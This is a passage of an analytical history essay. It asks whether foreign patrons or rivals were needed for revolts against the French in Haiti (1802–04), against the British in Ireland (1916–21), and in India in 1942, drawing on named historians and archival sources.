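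Nobody knows exactly how many people died on the French side. According to Girard, an incomplete register lists at least 32,000 dead soldiers and sailors for 1802 and 1803, and reliable accounts put the total at 50,000 to 60,000. The navy alone lost 8,000 men, perhaps a tenth of all the sailors in France. Nessler estimates in *The Rochambeau Genocide* that Bonaparte sent only 44,000 to 48,000 men, which is hard to reconcile with the higher total. That total could still be right if it includes ships' crews and colonists, or if Murgueitio Manrique's figure of about 56,000 men sent is more accurate.

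Historians also disagree about how many of these deaths were due to disease. McNeill attributes more than 50,000 to disease and only about 1,000 to combat. The combat figure is surely too low, since 600 Frenchmen died in the first attacks on a single fort, but disease still caused by far the most deaths.

### Guadeloupe and the defections of October 1802

In the summer of 1802, Leclerc tried to disarm the plantation workers. He largely succeeded in the south and west, but many in the north refused because they saw a gun as the only guarantee of freedom. Several bands there had never accepted the surrender of Louverture's generals. Christophe and Dessalines, who commanded the rural police, spent the summer hunting these bands for the French.

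Then news came that the French were restoring slavery on the island of Guadeloupe. A French law of 20 May 1802 had already kept slavery in colonies where abolition had never taken effect, such as Martinique, and left open the possibility of restoring it elsewhere. Frigates carrying 1,500 black deportees from Guadeloupe stopped at Cap, and people there concluded that Saint-Domingue would be next. Leclerc did not announce any such plan because he was afraid of losing his black troops, according to *The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase*, a history by the French national library (BnF).

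Black soldiers began deserting Leclerc's army in large numbers in August 1802, and in October most of the black and mixed-race officers, including Dessalines and Christophe, joined the revolt. By then Leclerc had roughly 3,000 healthy European soldiers and another 7,000 who were sick or wounded.

Fear of slavery probably turned the population against France, but it doesn't fully explain when the generals changed sides. They had served Leclerc for months while ordinary workers were already fighting him, and they left only when his army was too weak to punish them. Some may have stayed loyal until they were sure that France would restore slavery. Others were probably waiting to see who would win, as they had in the spring.

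Leclerc responded by calling for the killing of almost the entire black population. At Cap the French drowned up to 4,000 people in the harbour, including civilians and a whole colonial regiment that had not yet defected. Leclerc died of yellow fever in November. His successor, General Donatien de Rochambeau, continued the drownings and imported hundreds of attack dogs from Cuba, which he used against rebels and prisoners.

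The French position improved for a few months that winter. The fever eased, new troops arrived, and Rochambeau recaptured Fort-Liberté and Port-de-Paix. He still had many soldiers of colour, and his opponents were fighting each other. Nessler describes the war before late spring 1803 as much a conflict among rebel factions as one between the rebels and France. But in March 1803 a French attack on the southern port of Petit-Goâve failed badly, and the fever returned. Rochambeau's atrocities then did much to unite the factions behind Dessalines.

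### The British return

That same month, Decrès warned Rochambeau that war with Britain was imminent. Rochambeau and his admiral replied in May that they needed a strong fleet, or the British would blockade the ports, the rebels would get supplies from Jamaica, and France would lose the colony. Decrès had already ordered most of the large warships home. He and Bonaparte eventually stopped answering Rochambeau's letters.

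Britain and France went to war in May 1803, and by 1 July British warships were blockading Cap. In two weeks that summer the British captured 45 French vessels, several of which they added to their own squadron. They starved the French garrisons by stopping neutral merchants from bringing food. They also sold the rebels powder and ammunition, and supported them from the sea as the rebels captured one port after another. At the end of the summer, Rochambeau had about 7,000 men left, and between 2,000 and 3,000 were dying each month.

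In November Dessalines won the battle of Vertières, just outside Cap. Rochambeau loaded his last 3,900 troops onto ships, apparently hoping to slip through the blockade with the fortune he had made in the colony. But the wind was too weak, and the British captured the whole fleet and took the survivors to Jamaica as prisoners. On 1 January 1804 Dessalines declared Haiti's independence.

Britain came close to being the rebels' patron in these last five months, when it sold them arms and its ships helped them take ports. But it was fighting France for its own reasons, had agreed to the French reconquest two years earlier, and helped the rebels too briefly to count as a sustained supporter. The rebels also did not depend entirely on the British navy for arms. They had been buying weapons from British and American merchants since 1802, when both governments were at peace with France.

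### What the rebels needed in order to win

The revolt would probably have failed without yellow fever. In June 1802 Leclerc held the ports, and the rebels' best generals were working for him. Without the epidemic, he would have had perhaps 20,000 fit European soldiers by the autumn, with several thousand more on the way. News from Guadeloupe would still have caused risings, but Dessalines and Christophe would have had much less reason to think they could win. The rebels' best hope would have been the British blockade, since so large a French army could not have fed itself from a burned-out colony. Even then, Britain might have taken Saint-Domingue for itself, as it had tried to in the 1790s.

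The effect of the British war is harder to judge. Nessler thinks it "virtually assured French defeat", but BnF describes the French position as already critical early in 1803, and the order of events supports BnF's view. By the end of 1802, most of Leclerc's original army was dead and most of the black troops had defected. Rochambeau's recovery had ended by March 1803, about two months before the war began and three before the blockade. Bonaparte had also started to give up on his American plans. Of the 350 soldiers aboard one of the last ships to arrive from France, 102 had died on the crossing.

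Bonaparte knew that war was coming, which weakens this evidence. He may have abandoned the colony partly because he expected the British to cut it off. If there had been no war, and he had not expected one, he could have kept sending troops. They would have regained some ground each winter, as Rochambeau did, and the rebels might have gone on fighting each other. But the troops would have caught the fever each summer, and France would have needed many thousands of new soldiers every year just to hold a few ports. The rebels would probably still have won, perhaps a year or two later, or Bonaparte might have offered them self-government under the French flag.

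Without the rebel army, France would almost certainly have kept the colony. Yellow fever alone had never ended colonial rule. When the English conquered Jamaica in 1655, 47 per cent of their troops were dead within six months and half of the rest were ill. Later garrisons there lost about a fifth of their men every year, mostly to disease, yet Britain held the island in 1802. With nobody to fight, Leclerc could have sent most of his army home or up into the hills. War with Britain might have driven the French out, but the territory would then have become a British colony, probably with slavery.

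The rebels needed their own army and almost certainly needed the fever, but they could probably have won without the war of 1803. This looks like evidence against the weak version of the claim, that a revolt can succeed only if the ruler has rivals, but it is not very strong because France had a rival throughout. Even during the peace, Decrès feared a new war and so was willing to leave fewer large warships in the colony. More importantly, the army that beat Rochambeau had grown out of the earlier war among the empires, when Spain and France both armed former slaves because they were short of soldiers. Without that war, Leclerc might not have faced an experienced black army. Britain and Spain probably did more for Haitian independence by fighting France in the 1790s than Britain did with its 1803 blockade.

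### Independence without allies

Haiti still had no ally after it won. A French force stayed in Santo Domingo until 1809 and tried to bring back slavery there. The Haitians tried to dislodge it in 1805 but failed. Dessalines ordered the massacre of most of the remaining white colonists because he feared they would encourage Bonaparte to send another expedition.

France sent no second expedition while it was at war with Britain, but French governments still regarded Haiti as a rebel colony after the war ended. In 1825 a French fleet arrived with an offer of recognition in exchange for 150 million francs, and the Haitian government accepted. The rebels had defeated a French army without a patron, but twenty years later Haiti had no navy to match the French fleet and no ally willing to send one. In 2003 President Jean-Bertrand Aristide blamed the 1825 debt for Haiti's poverty and asked France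 to repay it with interest, but France refused.

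## Ireland, 1916 to 1921: American money, a guerrilla war and London's decision to settle

Irish rebels had help from a foreign government in 1798 and 1916, and Britain defeated them both times. In 1921, when no government was helping them, Britain gave up most of the island.

The rebels of 1798 had help from revolutionary France. The United Irishmen, a society of Protestants and Catholics who wanted an independent republic, had asked the French for an army. About 14,000 French soldiers sailed for Bantry Bay, in the south-west, in December 1796, but storms kept them from landing. The rising began without them in May 1798, and British forces had beaten the main rebel armies by the end of June. General Jean Humbert landed in the west two months later with about 1,000 Frenchmen. He won a battle at Castlebar but surrendered less than three weeks after landing.

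From 1801 Ireland had no parliament of its own and elected members of parliament (MPs) to Westminster. By the early twentieth century most Irish voters wanted Home Rule, a parliament in Dublin with limited powers. Unionists, most of them Protestants in the northern province of Ulster, wanted to keep the union with Britain and raised a militia to resist Home Rule. Westminster passed a Home Rule law in 1914 but suspended it because of the war with Germany.

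1914-1918-online's *Post-war Conflict (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2016) describes how a secret council within the Irish Volunteers, a nationalist militia, planned a wartime rising and asked Germany for help. Germany sent about 20,000 rifles in a disguised merchant ship, but the Royal Navy intercepted it and its crew sank the ship and its cargo. The council went ahead anyway, and on Easter Monday, 24 April 1916, the rebels seized buildings in central Dublin and proclaimed a republic. British troops defeated them within a week. More than 500 people died, and the army then shot fifteen of the leaders and imprisoned over 3,000 known or suspected rebels.

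The rebels lost in both years, even though they had a patron and Britain was fighting a dangerous rival. Ireland is an island next to Britain, so a patron could send only what got past the British navy. The German connection may even have harmed the rebels of 1916, because the courts martial charged them with helping the enemy.

The war with Germany helped Irish separatists more after the rising failed than before it. The executions turned many people in favour of the dead leaders, and voters began to leave the Home Rule party for Sinn Féin, a small party the public associated with the rising. In the spring of 1918 a German offensive left Britain desperate for soldiers, and David Lloyd George's government passed a law to extend conscription to Ireland. The government never enforced it, but Sinn Féin led the protests and got most of the credit for them.

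In December 1918 Sinn Féin won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats, while the Home Rule party fell from 68 seats to 6 (Matthews 2000, *The Irish Boundary Crisis and the Reshaping of British Politics*). The conscription crisis surely made Sinn Féin's victory bigger, but the party had been winning by-elections since 1917 and might have won a majority without it.

1914-1918-online traces the Irish crisis back to a 1909 scare about German battleships, which led Britain to build more of its own. The taxes to pay for them started a conflict with the House of Lords, which ended with the Lords losing the veto they had used against Home Rule. But the scare was an accidental cause, since naval scares do not usually lead to Irish revolts.

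### A rival government and a guerrilla war

Sinn Féin's MPs refused to sit at Westminster. In January 1919 they set up their own parliament in Dublin, Dáil Éireann (the Assembly of Ireland), and declared independence. Their president was Éamon de Valera, one of the few commanders of 1916 to escape execution. Michael Collins became finance minister and also ran intelligence for the Volunteers, now called the Irish Republican Army (IRA).

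London did not take the Dáil very seriously at first. Dorney, in *An unnecessary number of graves*, reports that Lloyd George thought the absent MPs would come round when they missed their salaries. Ward (2009), in *Churchill and the Anglo-Irish War 1919-1922*, describes a cabinet preoccupied with the peace treaties, demobilisation, strikes and Russia, and slow to see that it had a war in Ireland. The delay gave the rebels most of a year to organise.

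The IRA began by attacking the Royal Irish Constabulary (RIC), the armed police. Only about 15 policemen died in 1919, but neighbours shunned the others and their families. Hundreds resigned, and the rest withdrew to fewer barracks. Sinn Féin won the local elections of 1920, and councils across the country pledged allegiance to the Dáil. The Dáil set up its own courts and used Volunteers as police. By that summer, Britain could no longer govern much of the south and west.

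Ainsworth argues in *British Security Policy in Ireland, 1920-1921* (2001) that the government never had a clear security policy. It passed emergency laws and recruited new forces, then left commanders in Ireland to decide how to use them. About 7,000 British ex-soldiers joined the RIC, and the Irish called them Black and Tans because of their mixed uniforms. About 1,500 former officers served in a separate Auxiliary Division. Both forces took revenge for IRA attacks by burning homes, shops and creameries and killing suspects.

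The violence rose sharply at the end of 1920. On 21 November the IRA killed fourteen men in Dublin, most of them British intelligence agents. That afternoon police fired into the crowd at a football match and killed fourteen civilians. A week later an IRA column in County Cork destroyed an Auxiliary patrol, and in December Auxiliaries burned much of the centre of Cork city. Britain imposed martial law on eight southern counties, where the army began burning houses as an official punishment. By early June 1921 it had burned 191 houses. Some belonged to loyalist landlords who had rented them to the people the army wanted to punish.

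By early summer the IRA had only about 2,000 active fighters, according to The Irish Times' *The number who died for Irish freedom was small but their impact was huge*. They had 569 rifles, with about 20 bullets for each, and 477 revolvers. More than 4,000 men were in jail, including 19 brigade commanders. Britain had up to 80,000 soldiers and police in Ireland.

The death toll was low for a war that ended British rule in most of Ireland. The Irish Times gives 506 dead for the British forces and 491 for the IRA between 1917 and 1921. One British minister thought 506 was fewer than had died on the quietest day of the Western Front. These losses were too small to exhaust an army that had just fought Germany.

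Civilians also died in large numbers, though the figures conflict. Century Ireland's *Endgame 1921* (2021) puts all deaths in the first six months of 1921 at 999, while RTÉ's *Summer 1921* counts more than 700 civilians killed between January and July. RTÉ's figure is probably too high, because about 320 police and soldiers died in the first six months, which leaves fewer than 700 deaths for civilians and the IRA together.

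It is hard to say how close the IRA was to defeat. Ó Ruairc, in *The Truce*, thinks that its southern columns could have fought on indefinitely but that the Dublin Brigade was about to collapse. On 25 May it had burned the Custom House, a centre of British administration, but five of its men were killed and about eighty captured. One Dublin fighter later recalled wondering whether they would last another fortnight. Yet RTÉ counts 93 attacks on British forces in Dublin in June, up from 67 in April. Many were small, but the IRA needed far less ammunition to keep Britain from governing than it would have needed to defeat the army.

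### Selling bonds in America

The Dáil had courts, officials, envoys and a news service to pay for, and most of the money came from the United States. Adams reports in *Funding the new Republic* that the Dáil collected £1,120,328 and held it in Dublin during the war. Americans gave 67 per cent of this, or about £750,000. Another $3 million, worth about the same, was in American banks when the war ended.

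The largest sum came from a bond drive that de Valera launched in New York in January 1920, during a long tour of the United States. To avoid accusations of fraud, the organisers sold "bond certificates", which buyers could exchange for real bonds after other countries recognised the republic. The city's mayor bought the first one. By October, 276,219 people had subscribed $5,151,800, and three quarters of them had bought only a $10 certificate. De Valera told reporters that each subscriber was making "a free gift" and that the republic would repay the money only if it was recognised.

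The American government never recognised the republic, but it let the bond sale go ahead. Britain did not object either. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that a minister, Hamar Greenwood, told an MP in February 1920 that the government had made no representations to the American president about the bonds. American officials were stricter about weapons. In June 1921 customs officers at Hoboken, New Jersey, seized nearly 500 submachine guns bound for the IRA.

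The United States was not a patron, because the subscribers were private citizens and their government gave the rebels no arms, money or diplomatic backing. But by tolerating the sale, it gave the Dáil a place to raise money beyond Britain's reach. In Dublin, a magistrate named Alan Bell was tracking down the Dáil's bank accounts until the IRA shot him in March 1920, but nobody was doing that in New York. American officials could probably have stopped the sale, but 1920 was an election year and Irish Americans had many votes.

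Adams argues that American funds were crucial to the outcome of the war. Without them, the rival government could not have afforded so many officials and envoys, but their effect on the fighting is less clear. The IRA had only a few hundred rifles while $3 million lay in American banks, which suggests that its main difficulty was getting guns into Ireland. A patron with a navy might have solved that problem, though neither France nor Germany had managed to.

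Without the American money, the Dáil would still have had about £370,000. Ambushes were cheap, so the IRA would probably have survived, but the Dáil would have had fewer courts and less publicity abroad. The bond drive also gave more than a quarter of a million Americans a stake in the republic, and British ministers were worried about American opinion.

### How the cabinet changed its mind

The British government nearly agreed to a truce in December 1920. Patrick Clune, the Irish-born archbishop of Perth in Australia, carried messages between Lloyd George and the Dáil's leaders. Collins favoured a truce because he doubted the IRA could hold out if the British commanders got "a free hand for ruthlessness". But Lloyd George insisted that the IRA give up its weapons first, and his generals were talking of victory in six weeks.

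They missed that deadline and several later ones. Lloyd George now hoped to have the revolt under control in time for elections to two new parliaments in May. The Government of Ireland Act of 1920 had partitioned the island, giving separate and limited Home Rule to six northern counties with a Unionist majority and to the other 26. On 12 May the cabinet's nine Conservatives voted against offering a truce and its five Liberals voted in favour.

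The south was due to vote on 24 May, but Sinn Féin took 124 of the 128 seats unopposed. Its members did not intend to sit in a Home Rule parliament, so the Act could not work there.

The cabinet discussed the military position on the same day. *Ireland from Truce to Treaty* (Lawlor, 1980) lists the meeting among those leading up to the cabinet's decision on martial law. General Sir Nevil Macready, who commanded the army in Ireland, had warned ministers that his troops could not safely spend another winter there under the same conditions. The army would have to relieve the whole garrison by October. Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the British army, endorsed the warning.

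The cabinet at first chose to escalate. On 30 May Lloyd George told the Commons that he would strengthen the forces in Ireland (Hansard, 1921). On 2 June ministers secretly agreed to rule the south as a Crown Colony under martial law if its parliament was not working by mid-July. Seventeen more battalions went to Ireland between 14 June and 7 July.

In mid-June Macready said such a policy would require 20 more battalions, about 14,000 men. He wanted to close the ports, make everyone carry an identity card and treat membership of the Dáil or the IRA as treason. He said the army might have to execute 100 people a week. Even then, he would not guarantee success, and he told ministers to go "all out" or find another policy. Colonel Hugh Elles, a tank commander who had recently visited Ireland, reported that the army there was "besieged" and that under existing methods any reinforcements would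 be besieged too.

The alternative came largely from Jan Smuts, the prime minister of South Africa, who was in London for a conference. Smuts had fought the British as a guerrilla in the South African War of 1899 to 1902 and later served as a British general. He wrote to Lloyd George on 14 June, urging negotiation. He argued that with a northern parliament in place, nobody could accuse the government of forcing Ulster under Dublin's rule. He also suggested that King George V use his speech at the parliament's opening to offer peace.

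Lawlor cites the minutes of the same cabinet meeting, on 14 June, for both the dispatch of reinforcements and the King's speech. Ministers were evidently preparing for war and talks at the same time.

In Belfast on 22 June, the King appealed to all Irishmen "to forgive and forget". British soldiers arrested de Valera in Dublin the same day, apparently by coincidence. Lloyd George ordered his release and on 24 June invited him to London. De Valera would not negotiate without a truce, and Smuts and Lord Midleton, a southern Unionist, passed this on to the government. The fighting stopped at noon on 11 July in most of Ireland, though not in Belfast. The terms were very close to those Clune had sought seven months earlier, and the IRA kept its weapons.

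### Why London settled

Britain was short of soldiers. Its army had shrunk from about 3.8 million men at the end of the First World War to fewer than 370,000 by November 1920, while its empire had grown. Suppressing a revolt in Iraq in 1920 took 19 battalions from India. About 20,000 soldiers were in Egypt in mid-1921, and others were in Palestine, the Rhineland and Upper Silesia, on Germany's disputed border with Poland. Late in 1920 Wilson counted 28 battalions in England and 40 in Ireland, and thought the army was "pretty near disaster".

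But the shortage does not explain why Britain settled when it did. It was at its worst in mid-1920, when the government decided to escalate. By the following summer it had eased a little, and Britain sent seventeen battalions to Ireland in just over three weeks. Ministers could have tried a summer offensive, but they could not easily have relieved the garrison in October and then occupied a hostile country for years.

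Most of the soldiers elsewhere were holding down other subject peoples or occupying parts of a defeated Germany, not facing a rival power. In April 1921 the government brought eight battalions back to Britain because it feared unrest at home. Ireland is therefore better evidence than Haiti against the weak version of the claim, that a revolt can succeed only if the ruler has rivals. Other revolts in the empire tied down British troops much as a rival might have.

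Still, Ireland is an imperfect counterexample. Britain's army was small partly because the country was paying for the war with Germany, and it also had to police new territories gained in that war. In Ireland, as in Haiti, a rival of the ruling power had helped the rebels some years before they won.

Debt mattered mainly because it kept the army small. Ó Ruairc puts the cost of the Irish war at £20 million a year, which was only about 2 per cent of British government spending. Britain could have afforded that much more easily than a far larger army.

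American opinion clearly worried ministers. Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, told the cabinet in May that Britain was "getting an odious reputation" and poisoning its relations with the United States. Britain owed the Americans a great deal of money and would soon be discussing limits on naval building with them in Washington. This gave the United States leverage, though its government had made no threat and was not trying to free Ireland. But the cabinet voted against a truce at the same meeting where Churchill gave his warning, so American opinion was not decisive on its own.

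Many people in Britain were also disgusted by the reprisals. Reporters could reach Ireland easily, and the censor could not stop them from describing burned towns. Clergymen and a former commander of the Auxiliaries called for peace. In March Lloyd George's own constituency party warned him that he might lose his seat. Churchill's wife complained to him about the "Hunnish ways" of the Black and Tans. Army officers took this opposition seriously. Major Bernard Montgomery, later a famous general, thought a ruthless enough army could have won but that the public would never have allowed it.

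Between the cabinet's vote on 12 May and Lloyd George's invitation six weeks later, the southern election wrecked the government's political plan, Macready set out what a military one would require, and the northern parliament opened. Britain's overseas commitments, its debts and American opinion barely changed. The opening of the northern parliament mattered because Lloyd George depended on Conservative votes and many Conservatives were committed to the Ulster Unionists. Century Ireland cites the historian Ronan Fanning's view that the cabinet put securing partition ahead of peace. Once partition was secure, Conservatives could accept a deal with Sinn Féin with much less political damage.

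The older pressures had made Britain ready to consider a settlement, and the events of May and June led it to do so that summer. None of this would have happened without the IRA and the Dáil, which had made the south impossible to govern except by martial law.

Alfred Cope, a British official in Dublin who kept up secret contacts with Collins, disagreed. He thought violence on both sides had delayed a settlement that was available from the start. His colleagues had recommended dominion status, like Canada's, in 1920. But Lloyd George rejected their advice, and that December he was still refusing to let an Irish government control its own taxes or army. Dorney concludes that the guerrilla war won far more than Lloyd George had wanted to give, and the change in Lloyd George's offers supports this.

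### What the Treaty gave and withheld

Lloyd George offered Ireland dominion status with conditions on 20 July 1921, and de Valera rejected the offer. Formal negotiations began in October. De Valera stayed in Dublin and sent a delegation that included Collins and Arthur Griffith, the founder of Sinn Féin. British troops remained in Ireland throughout the negotiations, and according to Lawlor, Lloyd George kept reminding the Irish that the alternative to agreement was war. In early December he threatened them with "immediate and terrible war" if they did not sign, and they signed on 6 December.

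The Anglo-Irish Treaty created the Irish Free State, a dominion with its own parliament, taxes, police and army, rather than the republic the Dáil had declared. Members of its parliament had to swear an oath of fidelity to the King, and Britain limited the size of its army and kept three naval bases. Northern Ireland used its right to opt out in 1922, leaving the new state with 26 of the island's 32 counties. A commission was supposed to redraw the border, and many people expected it to transfer large areas to the south, but the governments suppressed its report in 1925 and left the border unchanged.

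A powerful ally might have helped the Irish get better terms. Hanley points out in *The Treaty* that no major power was willing to back Irish resistance to a settlement that looked generous from abroad. Many Irish Americans also thought it was good enough. The foreign public whose opinion had made it harder for Britain to go on fighting would have had much less sympathy for rebels who turned down dominion status.

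Some of the Treaty's opponents thought Lloyd George was bluffing. Harry Boland, a close associate of Collins, argued that Britain had too many imperial commitments to go back to war. He may have been right about a long war, but Britain still had an army in Ireland and could have started a short one. The IRA had recruited and trained during the truce, but its leaders were no longer in hiding and the public was enjoying the peace. Churchill had predicted that the IRA would find it very hard to start fighting again after a truce of six months or so.

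The Dáil approved the Treaty by 64 votes to 57, and much of the IRA rejected it. The resulting civil war lasted until 1923, and the Free State won. By then the British army had left the 26 counties. Hanley notes that about 4,000 of its soldiers had gone straight to India and Egypt. Britain never governed the 26 counties again, so the revolt succeeded by the standard used here, although nationalists north of the border remained under British rule.

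### Could Britain have reconquered Ireland?

Ainsworth concludes that Britain had neither the capacity nor the political will to fight to the end. To judge how much each mattered, one can ask whether Britain would still have settled if it had no troops tied down elsewhere, and whether it would have settled if nobody at home or abroad had known what its army was doing.

With enough soldiers, Britain could probably have crushed the IRA for a time. Macready thought so, and so did Montgomery, who expected the revolt to break out again "like an ulcer" as soon as the troops left. Montgomery's doubts are more convincing because officers generally had a motive to say that politicians had denied them victory, and some did.

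The South African War is the closest comparison, and British officials cited it in December 1920 as a reason to fight on. The Boers, farmers of mostly Dutch descent, fought a guerrilla war without help from any great power. Much of Europe and many British Liberals condemned Britain's conduct. Britain and its empire nevertheless sent about 450,000 soldiers, who burned farms and put civilians in camps where more than 25,000 Boer women and children died. The Boers surrendered in 1902, but Britain gave them self-government within about five years. In 1910 they became the leading group in a new dominion, which had much the same status as the Irish later gained without being defeated.

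If Britain had had that many soldiers to spare in 1921, but the same voters and newspapers, it would probably have tried martial law that summer, which might have reduced the IRA to a few bands in the hills. But Britain had already conceded limited Home Rule, and hardly anyone in London wanted to govern the south by force for ever. Ireland would probably have become a dominion anyway, perhaps five or ten years later and after many more deaths. If Britain had also not had to consider American opinion, the summer campaign would have been more likely still, but British voters would have been no more willing to support a permanent occupation.

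The result changes if the British audience is removed too. An army that could execute 100 people a week indefinitely, with nobody to object, would probably have reconquered Ireland and held it for decades. Another officer, Douglas Wimberley, thought that stern measures would easily have put down the revolt, but that hidden discontent would have flared up once the troops withdrew. He also recalled the brutal methods the army had used to finally crush the Scottish rising of 1745, after which the Highlanders never rose again, and was sure that the British public of 1921 would never have tolerated such methods.

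The Free State's conduct also suggests that harsh methods could defeat the IRA. It executed at least 77 prisoners during the civil war, compared with the 24 the British executed in 1920 and 1921, and it won in less than a year. Montgomery thought only an Irish government could have done this, and the Free State did have the support of most voters, which Britain lacked. A British army would have needed many more men and much more violence to get the same result. British voters would not accept that in 1921, and their opposition did not depend on any foreign power.

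## India in 1942: Japan, American pressure and a rising that failed

India's failure to win independence in 1942 suggests that a ruler's foreign enemies are not enough to free its subjects. Japan had just driven the British out of Malaya, Singapore and most of Burma, and its army was approaching the Indian border. The United States, Britain's most important ally, wanted the British to make concessions to Indian nationalists. That August the largest nationalist party demanded that Britain leave at once, and large parts of the country rose in revolt. Britain put down most of the revolt within about two months.

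### The Raj and the rebellion of 1857

British rule in India, known as the Raj, covered about 400 million people. Britain governed most of the territory directly, under a viceroy in Delhi, and supervised hundreds of Indian princes who ruled the rest. It had far too few officials and soldiers of its own to do this, so it depended on Indian clerks, police and troops.

By 1857, the East India Company, a British trading company with its own armies, had conquered most of India. In May of that year, Indian soldiers in its Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. One of their grievances was that the cartridges for their new rifles were said to contain cow and pig fat, which would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. The mutineers captured Delhi and made the aged Mughal emperor their figurehead, and landowners and peasants across much of northern India joined them.

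No foreign state helped the rebels. Britain, which had recently made peace with Russia and Persia, diverted soldiers bound for war in China and sent many more from home. The Company's other two armies, in Madras and Bombay, stayed mostly loyal, and troops from the Punjab, in the north-west, helped retake Delhi in September. By the end of 1858 the British had crushed nearly all resistance. The rebels' defeat fits both versions of the claim about outside help, because they had no patron and Britain had soldiers to spare. But they might have lost anyway, since only one of the three armies had rebelled.

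The British government took over from the Company in 1858 and reorganised the army to prevent another mutiny, raising the proportion of British soldiers and keeping most of the artillery in British hands. It also came to recruit heavily in the Punjab, which the historian Robert Johnson calls the army's preferred recruiting ground for generations in *Transitions* (2014).

### Congress and the war

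The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, was the largest nationalist party. From 1920 Mohandas Gandhi led it in campaigns of *satyagraha*, in which people refused to cooperate with the government and accepted beatings and prison without fighting back. A 1935 law gave the provinces elected Indian governments, and Congress was soon running most of them. In September 1939 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, declared India at war with Germany without consulting any Indian politicians, and the Congress governments resigned in protest.

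The Indian army still grew from about 200,000 men to more than two million by the end of the war, all of them volunteers. Congress also had a rival in the Muslim League, whose leader, Muhammad Ali Jinnah, wanted separate states for Muslims.

### Roosevelt raises the question

American leaders took little interest in India before they entered the war. *The President and the Mahatma*, by Venkataramani and Shrivastava, describes how two State Department officials suggested in 1941 that Britain treat India as an equal partner in the alliance. Their superiors refused to do anything that might "upset the Indian apple cart". That August President Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, issued the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of war aims in which they promised to respect every people's right to choose its own form of government. Churchill later announced that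 the promise did not apply to India, and Roosevelt did not publicly contradict him.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 gave Roosevelt a military reason to care about India. He raised the subject with Churchill in Washington that month. Churchill recalled in *The Hinge of Fate* that he reacted "so strongly and at such length" that Roosevelt never brought it up in conversation again. Roosevelt used envoys and telegrams instead. In late February 1942, after Singapore fell, he had Averell Harriman ask Churchill about the chances of a settlement with Indian leaders.

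Churchill replied that concessions might damage the army. In a telegram of 4 March that the State Department later published, *The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt* (1942), he wrote that his government was considering a promise of dominion status after the war. But he said Britain must not break with India's Muslims, whom he called "the main army elements on which we must rely". Muslims made up only about a third of the army. Two days later, according to a catalogue entry from the Churchill Archives Centre (1942), he forwarded Linlithgow's warning that promising India the right to secede would probably have a disastrous effect on Indian troops.

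Roosevelt then proposed a temporary government for India. In a telegram that the Churchill Archives Centre dates to 11 March, he compared India with the United States in the eighteenth century, when the former colonies tried a loose confederation before agreeing on a constitution. But he did not insist, and he admitted that India was "strictly speaking, none of my business" except as part of the war, according to research notes in Dickinson College's *March 22- April 12, 1942*.

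### The Cripps mission

That same day, Churchill told the House of Commons that he was sending Sir Stafford Cripps to India (*Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Announcement to the House of Commons*, 1942). Cripps was a left-wing member of the War Cabinet who knew several Congress leaders. Roosevelt's plan came too late to have prompted the mission, but American opinion had already influenced Churchill. When Linlithgow offered to resign over the mission, Churchill told him that the "general American outlook" made a purely negative attitude impossible.

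Two historians cited by Dickinson College differ on why Britain sent Cripps to India. Harold Gould thinks it was largely to satisfy the Americans, while Gary Hess also points to the Japanese capture of Rangoon, pressure from China and disagreement within the British government. Hess's account is more convincing, because Churchill recalled that most of his colleagues wanted to break the deadlock in India once Rangoon had fallen.

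The British War Cabinet's *Draft Declaration for Discussion with Indian Leaders* (1942), which Cripps took to Delhi, offered an Indian Union with dominion status. An Indian assembly would write the union's constitution after the war and could choose full independence. Provinces could stay out of the union, which would allow something like the separate Muslim states that Jinnah wanted. Until the war ended, Indian leaders could join the viceroy's council, but Britain would remain in charge of defence. Congress wanted a national government immediately, with ministers who had the powers of a real cabinet.

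Louis Johnson, a former US assistant secretary of war, reached Delhi on 3 April as Roosevelt's personal representative. He had asked a State Department official whether he could do much with the nationalists. The official replied that he probably could, but only with "the utmost care" (*Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Shaw) of a Conversation*).

Louis Johnson was not especially careful. Within two days of arriving, he asked Roosevelt to intervene with Churchill, and he was soon helping Cripps rewrite the proposals on defence. Linlithgow complained to London. According to Dickinson College's *March 6, 1942*, Churchill then questioned Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins, who was visiting London. Hopkins replied that Johnson was not the president's personal emissary, although Johnson's title was more or less that. The talks broke down soon afterwards. Hess doubts that Hopkins caused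 the breakdown, because the Indian National Congress might have rejected the revised proposals anyway.

On 11 April Roosevelt made his strongest appeal, asking Churchill to keep Cripps in India for one more attempt. He warned that Americans blamed Britain for the deadlock and would react very badly if Japan then conquered India. The message arrived at about three in the morning on 12 April, after Cripps had left. Churchill replied that he could not take responsibility for defending India if everything had to be reopened, and that a serious difference with Roosevelt would break his heart. He told Hopkins that he would rather resign than stir up more unrest in India with the Japanese so close.

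Roosevelt gave way, although Louis Johnson, his personal representative in India, still hoped to find a formula both sides could accept. Johnson reported in late April, in *The Personal Representative of the President in India (Johnson) to the Secretary*, that the Indian government had banned a Congress resolution about Rangoon, where officials had fled before the Japanese arrived and left the city to criminals. He warned that when Indians heard about further defeats in Burma, "we will be sitting on the powder keg". Roosevelt told him to stop looking for a formula because the position in India was "largely military", and Johnson went home in mid-May for health reasons.

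Roosevelt could have pressed Britain much harder, since it depended on American supplies. But he needed Britain's help to defeat Germany and Japan, and he was not prepared to risk the alliance for India. The United States was therefore a source of outside leverage but not a patron, and the Indian National Congress got only a few months of private diplomacy from it.

The diplomacy may have contributed to one lasting gain, Britain's public promise that India could become independent after the war. Britain did not withdraw the promise when Congress rebelled. In September, with Congress leaders in prison, Churchill told Parliament that the principles of Cripps's offer were still "the settled policy of the British Crown and Parliament" (*Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Report to the House of Commons*, 1942).

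### Quit India

After Cripps left, Congress raised its demands. In July its leaders met at Wardha, in central India, and called for British rule to end immediately. A few days later, an American diplomat named Berry questioned Jawaharlal Nehru, the best-known Congress leader after Gandhi. Nehru told him that Congress would no longer accept even the terms it had asked of Cripps, because Indians did not trust any British promise. Merrell sent Berry's account to Washington in *The Officer in Charge at New Delhi (Merrell) to the Secretary*.

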